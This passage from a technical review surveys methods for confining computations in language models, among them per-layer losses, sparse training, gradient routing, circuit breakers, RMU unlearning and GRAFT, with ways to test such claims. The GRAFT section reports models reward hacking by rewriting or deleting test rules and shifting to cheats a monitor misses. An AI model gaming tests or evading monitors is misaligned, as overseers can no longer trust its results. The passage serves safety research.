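The last row comes from a separate set of models with a larger vocabulary and less training. Kerce and Fox report that restricted mixing raises the loss by 2.5 to 8 per cent. The percentage increase in perplexity is considerably larger, because perplexity depends exponentially on the loss.

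The companion paper reports that interventions have fewer side effects in a model with separate streams. Suppressing "recency" heads, which attend more to a word when it comes later in the text, weakened the remaining attention to the sensible meaning of a pronoun by 0.16 standard deviations in the two-stream model and 0.67 in a standard transformer. But the two-stream model's recency heads were mostly in its last two layers, while the standard model's were in its first two. Suppressing an early head changes the input to every later layer, so depth alone could explain much of the difference. The test also measured only attention, not the models' answers.

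Two weeks after Kerce's experiment, *Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers* (Kerce, 2026) used a more informative design. It compared models with one or two streams, each with and without per-layer losses, keeping the number of parameters the same. The paper measured how many independent directions in a layer's output noticeably affect the predicted probabilities. In a standard transformer, the effective number was only 8 out of 516 at intermediate layers. Separate streams raised it by up to 22, even without per-layer losses. The losses also raised it, but by less.

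The number of directions that affect a layer's prediction matters for methods that steer a model by adding a vector to its residual stream. If there are few, a push towards one word can easily raise the probability of others too. But this number doesn't show what any head does, and it depends on how spread out the predictions are. A layer whose prediction puts all its probability on k tokens can have at most k − 1 such directions, so the number can rise simply because the prediction becomes less certain.

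Separate streams don't have to make a model worse. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) used one stream to predict the next token and another to store information for predicting later ones. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model matched a standard transformer trained on 47 billion tokens, using 2.6 times fewer tokens. They designed it for performance, and its streams divide the work differently from Kerce's, so this result is weak evidence about whether the heads become easier to separate.

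Streams also need different roles to divide the work. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* examined language models with several interchangeable residual streams and found that one stream carried most of the signal and the interpretable features. Giving the streams different starting points reduced this concentration. Kerce's design avoids the problem by fixing what each stream may hold, but heads can still share or duplicate work within the contextual stream.

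### Training with fewer active parts

Other methods are meant to separate functions by limiting how much of the network can take part in a computation. Like per-layer losses, they don't specify which part performs which function.

In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer model to work with many of its units switched off. Learned gates score the neurons and attention units for each input, and only the k highest-scoring ones stay on. The training loss adds the cross-entropy of this reduced model to that of the full one. After training, the researchers discarded the gates and ran the full model, which has the structure of an ordinary transformer.

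They then used an automated method to find the circuit for indirect object identification. The circuit had 79 connections in the ordinary model and between 30 and 70 in the eight self-ablating ones. Stricter limits didn't consistently give smaller circuits. When each layer chose its own units, the circuits had 36, 30, 54 and 36 connections as k fell from 8 to 4, 2 and 1. Perplexity was 5.73 in the ordinary model and between 6.47 and 6.97 in the self-ablating ones, an increase of 13 to 22 per cent.

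The search for circuits kept any connection whose effect exceeded a fixed threshold. A model that relies on many weak connections, or is worse at the task, could therefore appear to have a smaller circuit. Comparing circuits that perform equally well is safer.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) compared the circuits in sparse and ordinary transformers in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They tightened the limit during training until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could reach a given loss with every other part held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model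 with the same overall loss. Removing them severely harmed performance on the tasks.

A limit on weights discourages duplication more directly than a per-layer loss does. In the earlier three-layer example, layer 2 could repeat layer 1's calculation without raising any layer's loss. Under a limit on weights, the copy would use connections that could be more useful elsewhere.

One of the sparse circuits determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. Two neurons in the first layer detect the opening mark and its type, and a single attention head in a later layer copies the type to the end. This is close to the separation Kerce wanted. But the four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. The others may serve different behaviours, so removing the components might damage those too.

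*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from 2026, mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, but found that the circuits can misrepresent the model. The search for circuits found one of about 30 parts that did a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, with over 95 per cent accuracy. On a pronoun task, the full model chose correctly 81 per cent of the time when two people in a sentence had the same gender. Many of the circuits almost always got these sentences wrong, because the search had used only sentences with one man and one woman.

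The replication replaced removed parts with zeros instead of the averages Gao and colleagues used. This usually gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Its criticism applies to the search for circuits, not to sparse training itself. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) also found that researchers could explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

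The main drawback of sparse training is how much compute it needs. Gao and colleagues call their models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models. A year later, Barez and colleagues still describe sparse training as needing substantially more compute, and say it remains hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Per-layer losses need much less compute, particularly when training applies only a few at a time, but the evidence that they separate functions is much weaker.

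Spatial losses limit connections by length instead of number. They give each unit a position and add a penalty such as

λ Σ d_ij |w_ij|

where d_ij is the distance between units i and j and w_ij is the weight connecting them. A weight of 0.5 then costs four times as much over a distance of 4 as over a distance of 1, so units that work together have a reason to be close. Kerce and Fox cite earlier work in which constraints of this kind encouraged interpretable structure. Topographic losses instead reward neighbouring units for responding to similar inputs. They could make a function easier to find on a map of the network, but they might also increase redundancy, because units that respond alike may be able to stand in for one another.

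In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) provide some of the best-replicated evidence that a general training pressure can separate functions, though in very small networks. They trained a network with three hidden layers to do five calculations on the same pair of binary numbers, such as a + b and ab, and penalized the absolute size of every weight. They repeated each condition 30 times. After training, they silenced each weight in turn to see which calculations it affected. Keeping only the weights most important to one calculation preserved most of its accuracy and reduced accuracy on the others.

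They also scored how strongly the important weights' effects were concentrated on single calculations. In the deepest block of hidden-layer weights, the median score was 0.28 without the penalty, 0.48 with a weak one and 0.88 with a stronger one. A penalty on squared weights, which resembles the weight decay used for most language models, separated the calculations much less. The five calculations had separate outputs, which probably made them easier to separate in the last layers. A language model doesn't have separate outputs for different calculations.

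Even with a strong penalty, the first hidden layers still shared much of their computation between tasks. This sharing may be efficient, since all five calculations start from the same two numbers. If the same happened in a language model, even a well-separated function could depend on early layers that many other functions also need.

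## Directing a safety-relevant computation to a chosen place

Sparse training and per-layer losses don't specify which part of a network does what. An overseer often needs to choose this in advance, because monitoring a model's internal activity requires knowing where to look, and removing a capability requires knowing which part to cut.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, argue that people might be able to make a network safer without understanding all of it, by controlling the mechanisms behind a few critical properties, such as hazardous knowledge or the capacity to deceive. Overseers could then delete the part responsible, or raise an alarm when it becomes strongly active. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, suggest that a developer could also switch on a model's virology module for a vetted laboratory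 and leave it off for everyone else.

### Why the same loss at every layer confines nothing

Suppose that making a dangerous fact readable in any layer's output lowers that layer's cross-entropy by g. The table shows how much this lowers the total loss in a six-layer network, with either Kerce's weights or a weight of 1 on every layer.

| Where the fact is readable | Kerce's weights | Equal weights |
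|---|---|---|
| from layer 1 onwards | 1.25g | 6g |
| from layer 3 onwards | 1.20g | 4g |
| from layer 3 onwards, with a second copy written at layer 5 | 1.20g | 4g |
| at layer 6 only | 1.00g | 1g |

The total loss is lower when the network obtains the fact early and keeps it. The second copy doesn't change the total, so training puts no pressure on the network to remove it. Kerce's results are consistent with the first half of this argument. With per-layer losses, 26 per cent of predictions settled only in the last layers, compared with 42 per cent without them, though the readouts may explain part of that difference.

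Confining the computation means that only weights in the chosen part of the network produce the fact. The fact can still appear in later layers, since it has to reach the output. A uniform loss lets any weights produce it, so confinement requires a further term or rule that discourages the computation everywhere else.

A rule about which weights learn from which data can keep dangerous knowledge out of the rest of the network, because the weights outside the chosen part are never updated on dangerous text. A penalty that switches off the chosen part, runs the network on dangerous text and rewards bad predictions could leave that knowledge in place. The network could earn the reward by giving the right words extremely low probabilities, which is possible only if the remaining weights still encode which words are right.

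The rule also has to specify where the computation should happen. The limit on active units used by Ferrao and colleagues did not specify this, and neither did a loss that Roland and colleagues mention, which discouraged interaction between clusters of units. That loss produced smaller circuits but did not increase specialization by task.

### A labelled loss at one layer

The simplest aimed method adds a readout at layer k and trains it to recognize harmful text:

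L = L_final + μ L_harm(h_k)

L_harm is the readout's classification loss, weighted by μ, and its gradient flows into layers 1 to k. This should make harmfulness easier to read at layer k, but it doesn't stop other layers from representing harmfulness too. The model could also lower the loss by writing a flag into the residual stream that only the readout uses.

Making a computation easier to read can still be useful. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested readouts of this kind on frozen trunks, using layer 16 of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and the last layer of Llama-3-8B. Whenever the readout flagged a token in the model's answer, they stopped the model and substituted a refusal. Across five settings, four of them attacks, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 80.6 to 19.0 per cent for Mistral and from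 32.6 to 9.0 per cent for Llama. Small nonlinear readouts lowered these figures further, to 14.3 and 6.8 per cent. The attackers did not know about the readout and did not try to fool it.

### Losses on hidden states for harmful inputs

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, came with an unlearning method that acts on a single layer. Its loss is

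L = ‖h(x_f) − (h₀(x_f) + c·d)‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

where h and h₀ are the layer's outputs in the updated and original models, x_f is hazardous text and x_r is ordinary text. The first term pushes the state for hazardous text in a direction d, scaled by c. To find d, the researchers gave the original model two prompts, "You are a novice at" some hazardous topic and "You are an expert at" it, and subtracted the second state from the first. The second term keeps the states for ordinary text where they were. Training changed only the chosen layer and the two before it, which made the method cheap enough for a model of 34 billion parameters.

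In that model, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 76.3 to 30.9 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, the general exam, fell from 72.9 to 69.0 per cent. The method was less precise than it appears from these totals, since a 7-billion-parameter model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the later and more widely used form, replaces the novice target with a vector c·u. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives its loss as

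L = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

with u a random direction that stays fixed throughout. Every hazardous input should then produce the same meaningless state at the chosen layer.

This is suppression at one layer. If training changes only three layers, the others keep their original weights and whatever knowledge those weights hold. Linear probes on the WMDP models do barely better than chance at every layer, but they test the hidden states, which the loss has scrambled, rather than the weights above and below. A blog post, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, reached that conclusion for a 7-billion-parameter model. One explanation, from *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), is that RMU's gradient lies largely along the directions in which hidden states vary most, and later training can easily reverse changes in those directions.

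Zou and colleagues' circuit breakers use a different target. For harmful text, their rerouting loss is

L_s = max(0, cos(h₀, h))

It falls to zero once the new state is at right angles to the original. A second loss, L_r, measures how far the states for harmless text have moved. At step t of T, training minimizes

α(1 − t/2T) L_s + α(t/2T) L_r

For Llama-3-8B, α was 10 and T was 150, so the weight on rerouting fell from 10 to 5 while the weight on preservation rose from 0 to 5. The researchers applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 and trained small adapters (sets of added weights) in layers up to 20. Training took 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

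The choice of examples mattered as much as the loss. A model that has learned to refuse rarely enters the harmful states that the loss is meant to change, so the researchers removed the harmful requests from many examples and kept the harmful answers. They also added refusals to the text whose states the loss was meant to preserve.

The average success rate of harmful requests over ten settings fell from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent for Llama and from 76.7 to 9.8 per cent for Mistral. Scores for conversation and general knowledge changed little, though Llama's refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.2 to 6.2 per cent. Protection was weaker for categories of harm unlike those in the training set.

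A network can satisfy the loss while keeping all the information in its original states. If the original state is (3, 4), then (−4, 3) has a cosine of zero with it and satisfies the loss perfectly. A model could turn every harmful state by 90 degrees in this way, and a later layer with suitable weights could turn it back. When Zou and colleagues fed Llama the opening of a harmful answer, its states changed sharply from layer 10 onwards but hardly at all at layer 5, so the computation up to layer 5 was running as before. They suggest that a monitor could watch for this sharp change and stop the output. Circuit breakers therefore suppress harmful behaviour at two known layers and make the moment of suppression easy to detect, but they don't confine the computation to those layers.

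### Safety training for intermediate exits

In a model with early exits, the location of a safety mechanism is a practical problem. For example, if refusal depends on layer 20, the model may never refuse when it answers from layer 12.

*Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024) found a weakness of this kind in models that answer questions about pictures. In these models, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, which a language model takes as input. Skipping some of the encoder's later layers and passing on an intermediate output made harmful answers significantly more likely in all three models tested (LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2). The language model had presumably learned to behave safely with the encoder's usual output, and the intermediate outputs were unfamiliar to it.

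Their remedy applies reinforcement learning from human feedback layer by layer. A reward based on human preferences scores the answers produced from an intermediate exit, and training makes the better answers more likely while limiting how much each update can change the model. This consistently reduced the harm from early exits on three datasets.

The result is suppression at more places, which is in one respect the opposite of confinement. Overseers who want to remove a capability would like it to be in one part of the network, but a refusal that must work at every exit has to be available at all of them. A uniform per-layer loss encourages the network to make information available early and everywhere, so it suits refusing at every exit much better than removing a capability.

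### Interchange intervention training

Interchange intervention training, developed by Geiger and colleagues, uses a diagram of the intermediate results that a network should compute and how each one affects the answer. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, count it among the methods that use supervision to localize what a network learns. It works like this:

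1. Choose a place in the network for one intermediate result in the diagram.
2. Run the network on two inputs, A and B.
3. Run it on A again, but replace the activity at the chosen place with the activity from B.
4. Work out from the diagram what the answer should be if that one result came from B and everything else from A.
5. Train the network to give this answer, alongside its ordinary loss.

The three-layer network at the start of the report shows why this training loss differs from a per-layer loss. Layer 1 uses u to record whether a and b differ, layer 2 records the same thing in v, and the network answers yes if u + v is above 3/4. Suppose a and b differ in input A and match in input B. Moving u from the run on B into the run on A should change the answer to no. But layer 2 still writes 1 into v, so the sum is 1 and the answer stays yes. The training loss penalizes this mistake, and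 the network can correct it by no longer relying on the copy in v. Without that copy, u + v is 0 and the answer is no, as it should be.

This method can confine a computation to the chosen place, at least for the swaps used in training. Each swap inserts an ordinary value, so a backup that responds only when the chosen place fails completely could survive training. The larger difficulty is drawing the diagram the method requires. One could draw it for a refusal, with a single intermediate result for whether the request is harmful, but nobody has a comparable diagram for everything a model knows about virology.

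### Gradient routing

Gradient routing needs labels for the data but no diagram. It uses the same stop-gradient operation as local learning, but the example determines where the gradient stops. Cloud and colleagues replace a layer's output x with

m·x + (1 − m)·sg[x]

where m is a mask chosen for each example and each unit. The gradient passes through where m is 1 and stops where m is 0. Masks can also take values in between, or below zero.

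Their first demonstration was a network that compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructed them. They sent the gradients for digits 0 to 4 to the first half of the numbers and those for 5 to 9 to the second half, and penalized large values. To check the split, they trained a separate decoder on the second half alone. It reconstructed 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4.

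Cloud and colleagues sent the gradients for the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream in a language model with 303 million parameters. After training, that dimension was also linked to "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Texas", although they had not routed the gradients for those words. They call this absorption. Once a part of the network can help with some examples, it also helps with similar examples that nobody labelled. That lowers the error on those examples, so the rest of the network has less to learn from them.

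A two-weight model makes the idea concrete. Let the prediction be (a + b)x, where x is the input and also the correct answer, and let training minimize the squared error. The weight a is the chosen part and b is the rest of the network. Both start at zero. A fraction p of the examples carry a label, and the labelled ones update only a. Since a learns from every example and b from a fraction 1 − p of them, they reach

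a = 1/(2 − p),  b = (1 − p)/(2 − p)

Deleting a leaves b. Data filtering discards the labelled examples and trains on the rest, but the model eventually learns the whole task if the filter misses even a few examples.

| Share of examples labelled | Ability left after routing and deletion | Ability left after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 1 |

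With no labels, deleting a would leave 0.5, so routing on a fifth of the data helps little here. Putting the labelled examples first could change that, because a would reach 1 while b was still at zero, and b would stay there.

To remove capabilities from language models, Cloud and colleagues add extra units to some layers, route selected words in the unwanted text to those units during training, and then delete the units. A short round of ordinary training repairs the damage. They tried this on a 28-million-parameter model of children's stories, treating stories that mentioned forests or trees, a fifth of the total, as unwanted. When some of those stories lacked labels, the method removed more of the unwanted ability than filtering did, but it made the model worse on the other stories. With complete labels, the removal was hardest to undo with filtering. After the researchers corrected for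 the general damage, their method's removal was no harder to undo than RMU's.

Their largest test used a model of 700 million parameters. They routed 20 words, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting the units raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the units were clearly not confined to virology. After some repair training and a brief attempt to restore the virology, the increases were 0.18 on virology texts and 0.03 on web text. The remaining damage was therefore greater for virology, but the deletion itself failed the strict standard that removal should affect little else.

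*Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports a similar problem with using gradient masking to send repeated text to separate units. The model was worse than an ordinary one even before the researchers removed those units, and the longer it trained, the more their removal affected its loss on new text. The rest of the network can come to depend on the separate units while they are present.

### Selective gradient masking and removable modules

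In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) dealt with this dependence by training the network to work without its reserved part. Their method, selective gradient masking, handles three kinds of data differently.

| Data | Reserved part during the forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| labelled as unwanted | on | reserved part only |
| labelled as acceptable | off | all the others |
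| unlabelled | on | all |

They also let gradients pass through the whole network and then discard the updates to weights outside the reserved part. Cloud and colleagues instead blocked gradients as they flowed back through the network, which distorts the gradients that reach earlier weights and still lets some unwanted text update weights outside the reserved part.

A 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia had one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer reserved for biology. After the reserved part was deleted, the model was worse at biology than a model trained without the biology articles, and even worse than one trained without the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well. It still knew more about those neighbouring subjects than the latter model did. Labels covered whole articles, so plenty of biology remained in articles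 with other labels, and the reserved part seems to have absorbed much of it. The method needed 5 to 6 per cent more training compute to reach the same general performance.

Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly, in a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the unwanted language. With all the masks off, Spanish text produced much larger relative gradients in the reserved weights than in the others. This is good evidence that unlabelled examples mostly update the intended weights, at least when the distinction is as sharp as that between two languages.

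Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several capabilities at once. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module for each restricted subject next to every feed-forward network. Text on a restricted subject runs through the shared network and the matching module. The module is always updated on this text, while the shared weights are updated only with a set probability. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module so that the shared network learns to work with or without one.

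Each model's score on a subject is its compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 1 means the model is as good on that subject as the ordinary one. A model that has lost a subject entirely still scores well above zero, because general language skill helps it predict any text. With GRAM, for example, a small model of children's stories scored 0.61 on one removed topic, and a model that had never seen the topic scored 0.65.

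An 800-million-parameter GRAM model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp nearly matched a set of separately filtered models, using about a fifth of their total training compute. By design, the shared weights had a 50 per cent chance of learning from each batch of restricted text, so the restricted knowledge was only partly confined to the modules. Raising a module's output from zero to full strength smoothly restored the model's knowledge of that subject and left general performance unchanged.

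With complete labels, Roland and colleagues did about as well without routing as with it. They trained the shared network on general text only, froze it and fitted a small adapter for each subject. The shared network was never trained on the restricted subjects, so it couldn't learn them. GRAM did better when the researchers removed half the labels. Its average compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters, which had to treat unlabelled text as general. GRAM also did better when several modules were on at once.

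GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though the researchers trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, calls the results preliminary. It has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is unsure whether it will.

### Routing unwanted behaviour during later training

Ward and colleagues apply routing to an existing model to target reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend, such as by rewriting the test it is supposed to pass. A monitor can flag such cases, but punishing the model for them may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

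Their method, GRAFT, freezes the original model and gives it two adapters, one to keep and one to discard. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The model attempts tasks with both adapters on, and the monitor flags some of the attempts as cheating.
2. Flagged attempts update only the adapter to be discarded, at double strength.
3. Unflagged attempts update both adapters.
4. The model also practises with only the kept adapter on, usually on tasks that offer no way to cheat.

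The monitor never changes the reward, so evading it brings no advantage. At the end, the developers delete the second adapter.

In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model had to combine given numbers into a target number and return both its solution and the test for it. The monitor could detect only one way of cheating, a test that passes everything. When the researchers penalized this, the model instead deleted one of the test's rules on about 26 per cent of attempts. Under GRAFT, the full model cheated on up to 38 per cent of attempts, always by the method the monitor could detect. Deleting the adapter brought cheating of every kind close to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. With two adapters but no routing, the model left after deletion still cheated on about 22 per cent of attempts.

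The near-zero rate is less convincing as evidence of absorption because the model had found one successful way to cheat and never developed the others, so the kept adapter had no unflagged cheating to learn from. Further tests in six toy settings are more informative. In some of them, the model used undetectable cheats throughout training, and deletion still removed most of the cheating. But Ward and colleagues describe their evidence for absorption as weak, and they did not find the clear separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues reported.

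The largest GRAFT experiment trained a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the attempts involved cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did, while the model before this training and a model trained on perfectly filtered data both cheated on about 30 per cent. Without such a prompt, GRAFT had no clear advantage over most of the alternatives. Each method had a single training run.

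Confinement alone can't explain why the trained model cheats less than the untrained one. Deleting an adapter doesn't change the frozen weights, which already contained whatever the original model had learned about cheating. The kept adapter must have learned to attempt the tasks without cheating. GRAFT confines what a model learns in later training and may also suppress what it learned before.

### Labels and scale compared

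| Method | What it achieves | Tolerance of imperfect labels | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled readout on a frozen trunk | easier reading | not varied | 8 billion |
| Hidden-state unlearning | suppression at one layer | poor when Cloud and colleagues left labels out | 34 billion |
| Circuit breakers | suppression at two layers | weaker for unfamiliar kinds of harm | 8 billion |
| Original gradient routing | partial confinement | better than filtering when labels were missing | 0.7 billion |
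| Selective gradient masking | confinement | better than filtering at every rate of missing labels tested | 0.25 billion |
| GRAM | confinement, partial by design | much better than filtering with half the labels missing | 5 billion |
| GRAFT | confinement of newly learned behaviour | worked with a fifth of the cheating labelled | 32 billion |

The model sizes in the last column come from tasks of differing difficulty. All the models above 5 billion parameters had their main abilities before the method was applied, and the researchers changed a few layers or added adapters. The largest model trained to put a capability in a chosen place while first learning it had 5 billion parameters, well below the size of leading models.

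The kind of labelling error matters as well as the amount. In most of these experiments the missing labels were a random sample, so the labelled examples resembled the unlabelled ones and absorption was likely to work. A real classifier is more likely to miss a whole type of dangerous text, such as a subject discussed in unusual terms. Ward and colleagues came closer to this by testing monitors with fixed blind spots, but they used simple rules to create them. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Ward and colleagues also chose the labelled examples at random.

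No amount of labelling solves the problem of overlap, because much of what someone would need to know to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. Cloud and colleagues hope that routing can isolate a narrower set of capabilities than filtering can, but accept that removing one capability may unavoidably harm others that depend on the same knowledge.

### Combining a target with a restriction

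A per-layer loss can specify what a layer should make available, and gradient routing can specify which weights may learn it. Some unlearning methods already let the user choose both a target layer and which weights to update. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) disturbs selected features at one layer and updates only that layer's feed-forward network. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses the unlearning method RMU and sets the target layer and the trainable weights separately. But both start with a trained model and scramble its hidden states.

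The following design, for use while a model is still learning, is a proposal. Engineers would reserve some attention heads and feed-forward units in the layers up to layer k, then train on

L = L_final + μ y L_k(r)

where r is the combined output of the reserved units. L_k is the loss of a readout that sees only r, and y is 1 for text labelled as dangerous and 0 for everything else. On dangerous text, L_k could train the readout to predict the next token, and both losses would update only the reserved units and the readout. On text known to be harmless, the reserved units would be off. Unlabelled text would train the whole network in the usual way.

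The extra loss should make the reserved part learn the subject faster and more completely. In the two-weight model, it would add a term that is lowest when a = 1, so only a = 1 and b = 0 would minimize both losses. Without that term, any pair of weights that added up to 1 fitted the data, and b kept a third of the ability when half the labels were missing.

That example makes the design look better than it is, because squared error penalizes a duplicate for making the prediction too large, whereas cross-entropy can slightly reward one. So in a language model, the extra loss would not be enough without the routing rule. Neither would stop the shared layers from learning general biology and supplying most of what the computation needs.

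The design would give a monitor a fixed place to read, since r should be informative on dangerous text and of little use on other text. It would suit refusal less well than knowledge. The reserved part would have to stay in the model for refusal to work, so an attacker with the weights could delete it, and any exit below layer k might lack the refusal.

Four small networks would be enough for a first trial: one with only the extra loss, one with only the routing rule, one with both and one with neither. Shilov and colleagues' results suggest that routing alone would do well, so the extra loss is worth adding only if the network with both clearly beats the one with only routing, particularly when many labels are missing.

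## Testing a claim that a computation is confined

A trial of that design would need a test of whether the dangerous knowledge had ended up in the reserved units, and any claim that a per-layer loss has confined a computation needs a similar test. Researchers should settle the test procedure before training, because with so many layers, components and datasets to choose from, they could easily find a favourable result afterwards.

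| Test | Failure it catches | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Train a control that differs only in the loss | the architecture, data or extra training did the work | the control separates the computation just as well |
| 2. Repeat both with several random seeds | one lucky run | the effect shrinks or changes sign in other runs |
| 3. Fit new probes to every layer of both | only the readout changed | the difference between the models disappears, or a probe recovers what the output no longer gives |
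| 4. Choose components on one dataset and ablate them on another | selection by chance, or components tied to one kind of prompt | the damage is much smaller on the second dataset |
| 5. Compare damage to the target with damage elsewhere | general harm | other abilities suffer about as much |
| 6. Ablate likely backups along with the components | a second copy | the target loses much more than it did from the first ablation |
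| 7. Fine-tune what is left | suppression instead of removal | the ability returns faster than in a network that never had it |

### Controls and repeated runs

*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) has a good example of the first test. Some unlearning methods update only the weights most sensitive to the unwanted data, and the paper tests whether the choice of weights matters. It compares three versions that start from the same trained network and use the same objective, learning rate and number of passes through the data. One updates the most sensitive weights, another updates a random set of equal size, and the third updates all the weights. Without the random set, researchers could easily credit the choice of weights with an effect that updating any set of that size would have had.

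The control for per-layer losses should have the same initial weights, architecture, data order and number of updates, with λ set to zero. If the extra losses change the quality of the full model, researchers should also compare the two networks at equal final loss. Testing a claim that knowledge was removed requires a third network, trained without the dangerous text, to show how well a network can perform without that knowledge.

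In Jiang's test of a small Mamba model on parity, removing every direction the probes found lowered relative accuracy by an average of 0.46 over four runs, with a standard deviation of 0.40. The standard error is 0.20, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 1.10, which is consistent with anything from no damage to complete failure.

Some of the variation between runs can come from the analysis. On another task, two layers of a small Mamba model tied for the most accurate probe, so the "best" layer was the third in some runs and the fourth in others. Ablating one direction lowered relative accuracy by 0.12 to 0.14 at one of these layers but did not lower it at the other. Jiang's remedy is to always take the shallowest layer whose probe accuracy is within half a percentage point of the best.

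### How many cases to test

Kerce's Winograd result, a mean effect of 1.15 points with a spread of 6.32 points between cases, gives an idea of how much data an ablation needs. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a mean effect δ at the 5 per cent significance level, when cases vary with standard deviation σ, the number of cases is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

n = 7.84 × (6.32/1.15)² ≈ 237

The 1.96 sets the significance level and the 0.84 sets the power. With the 50 cases Kerce used, the chance of detecting an effect of this size is about 25 per cent. With that many cases, an effect would have to be about 2.5 points to be detected 80 per cent of the time.

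Showing that the effect is larger than in the control takes slightly more data, about 260 cases. This estimate is based on the 1.10-point difference between the two models' effects and a spread of about 6.35 points in that difference, assuming the models' variations are independent.

These numbers assume that the measured effect equals the true effect. If the true effect were half as large, the first calculation would give about 950 cases. It is safer to plan for the smallest effect that would matter to an overseer. More cases also can't replace more training runs, since a thousand cases from one pair of networks give a precise estimate for only that pair.

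### New probes and the right baseline

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) tested several methods for removing a class from an image classifier. One method trains the network on random labels for that class. After applying each method, the researchers froze the network's trunk and fitted a new linear readout using pictures of every class, including the removed one. These are the results for one class of CIFAR-10.

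| Network | Output accuracy on the removed class | Accuracy of a new linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98% | 94.02% |
| After training on random labels | 0% | 92.49% |
| Retrained from scratch without the class | 0% | 77.35% |

The second network's output no longer identifies the class at all, but its trunk still separates the class almost as well as before. The right baseline is the retrained network in the third row, because a network that was never trained on aeroplanes can still learn features from ships and birds that happen to separate aeroplanes from everything else. The second network seems to have kept nearly everything when compared with guessing, which would be right 10 per cent of the time, but its accuracy is about 15 percentage points above that of the retrained network.

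For one class of CIFAR-100, the probe scored lower on the network trained with random labels (79.0 per cent) than on the retrained network (85.2 per cent), so its score on the first network is no evidence that anything was left behind.

Gao and colleagues traced much of the apparent forgetting to the final readout. Its weights for the removed class no longer aligned with the average features of that class, while its weights for the other classes still did. When they froze the trunk and trained only the readout on random labels, accuracy on the removed class was again zero, and accuracy on the others was 93.39 per cent, slightly higher than when they trained the whole network. Output accuracy therefore can't show whether the trunk has changed.

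They then prevented the mismatch by fixing each class's readout weights to the average of its features. This helped some methods much more than others. With one method, the new probe's accuracy on the removed class fell from 85.29 to 31.16 per cent, but with random labels it fell only from 92.49 to 85.71.

Language models can show a similar pattern across depth. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's hidden states on the same inputs before and after unlearning. The states stayed very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only after that. The paper concludes that the knowledge remains largely intact and that unlearning mainly changes how the model turns it into output. The similarity is good evidence that the early computation hasn't changed, but a new probe at those layers would be needed to test whether their hidden states contain the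 answer.

Probes can also miss knowledge. They failed to find it in models unlearned with RMU, the method that scrambles hidden states. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that attackers could still extract the information from those models. A low probe score is therefore not enough for a network to pass the test.

### Choosing the components and removing them

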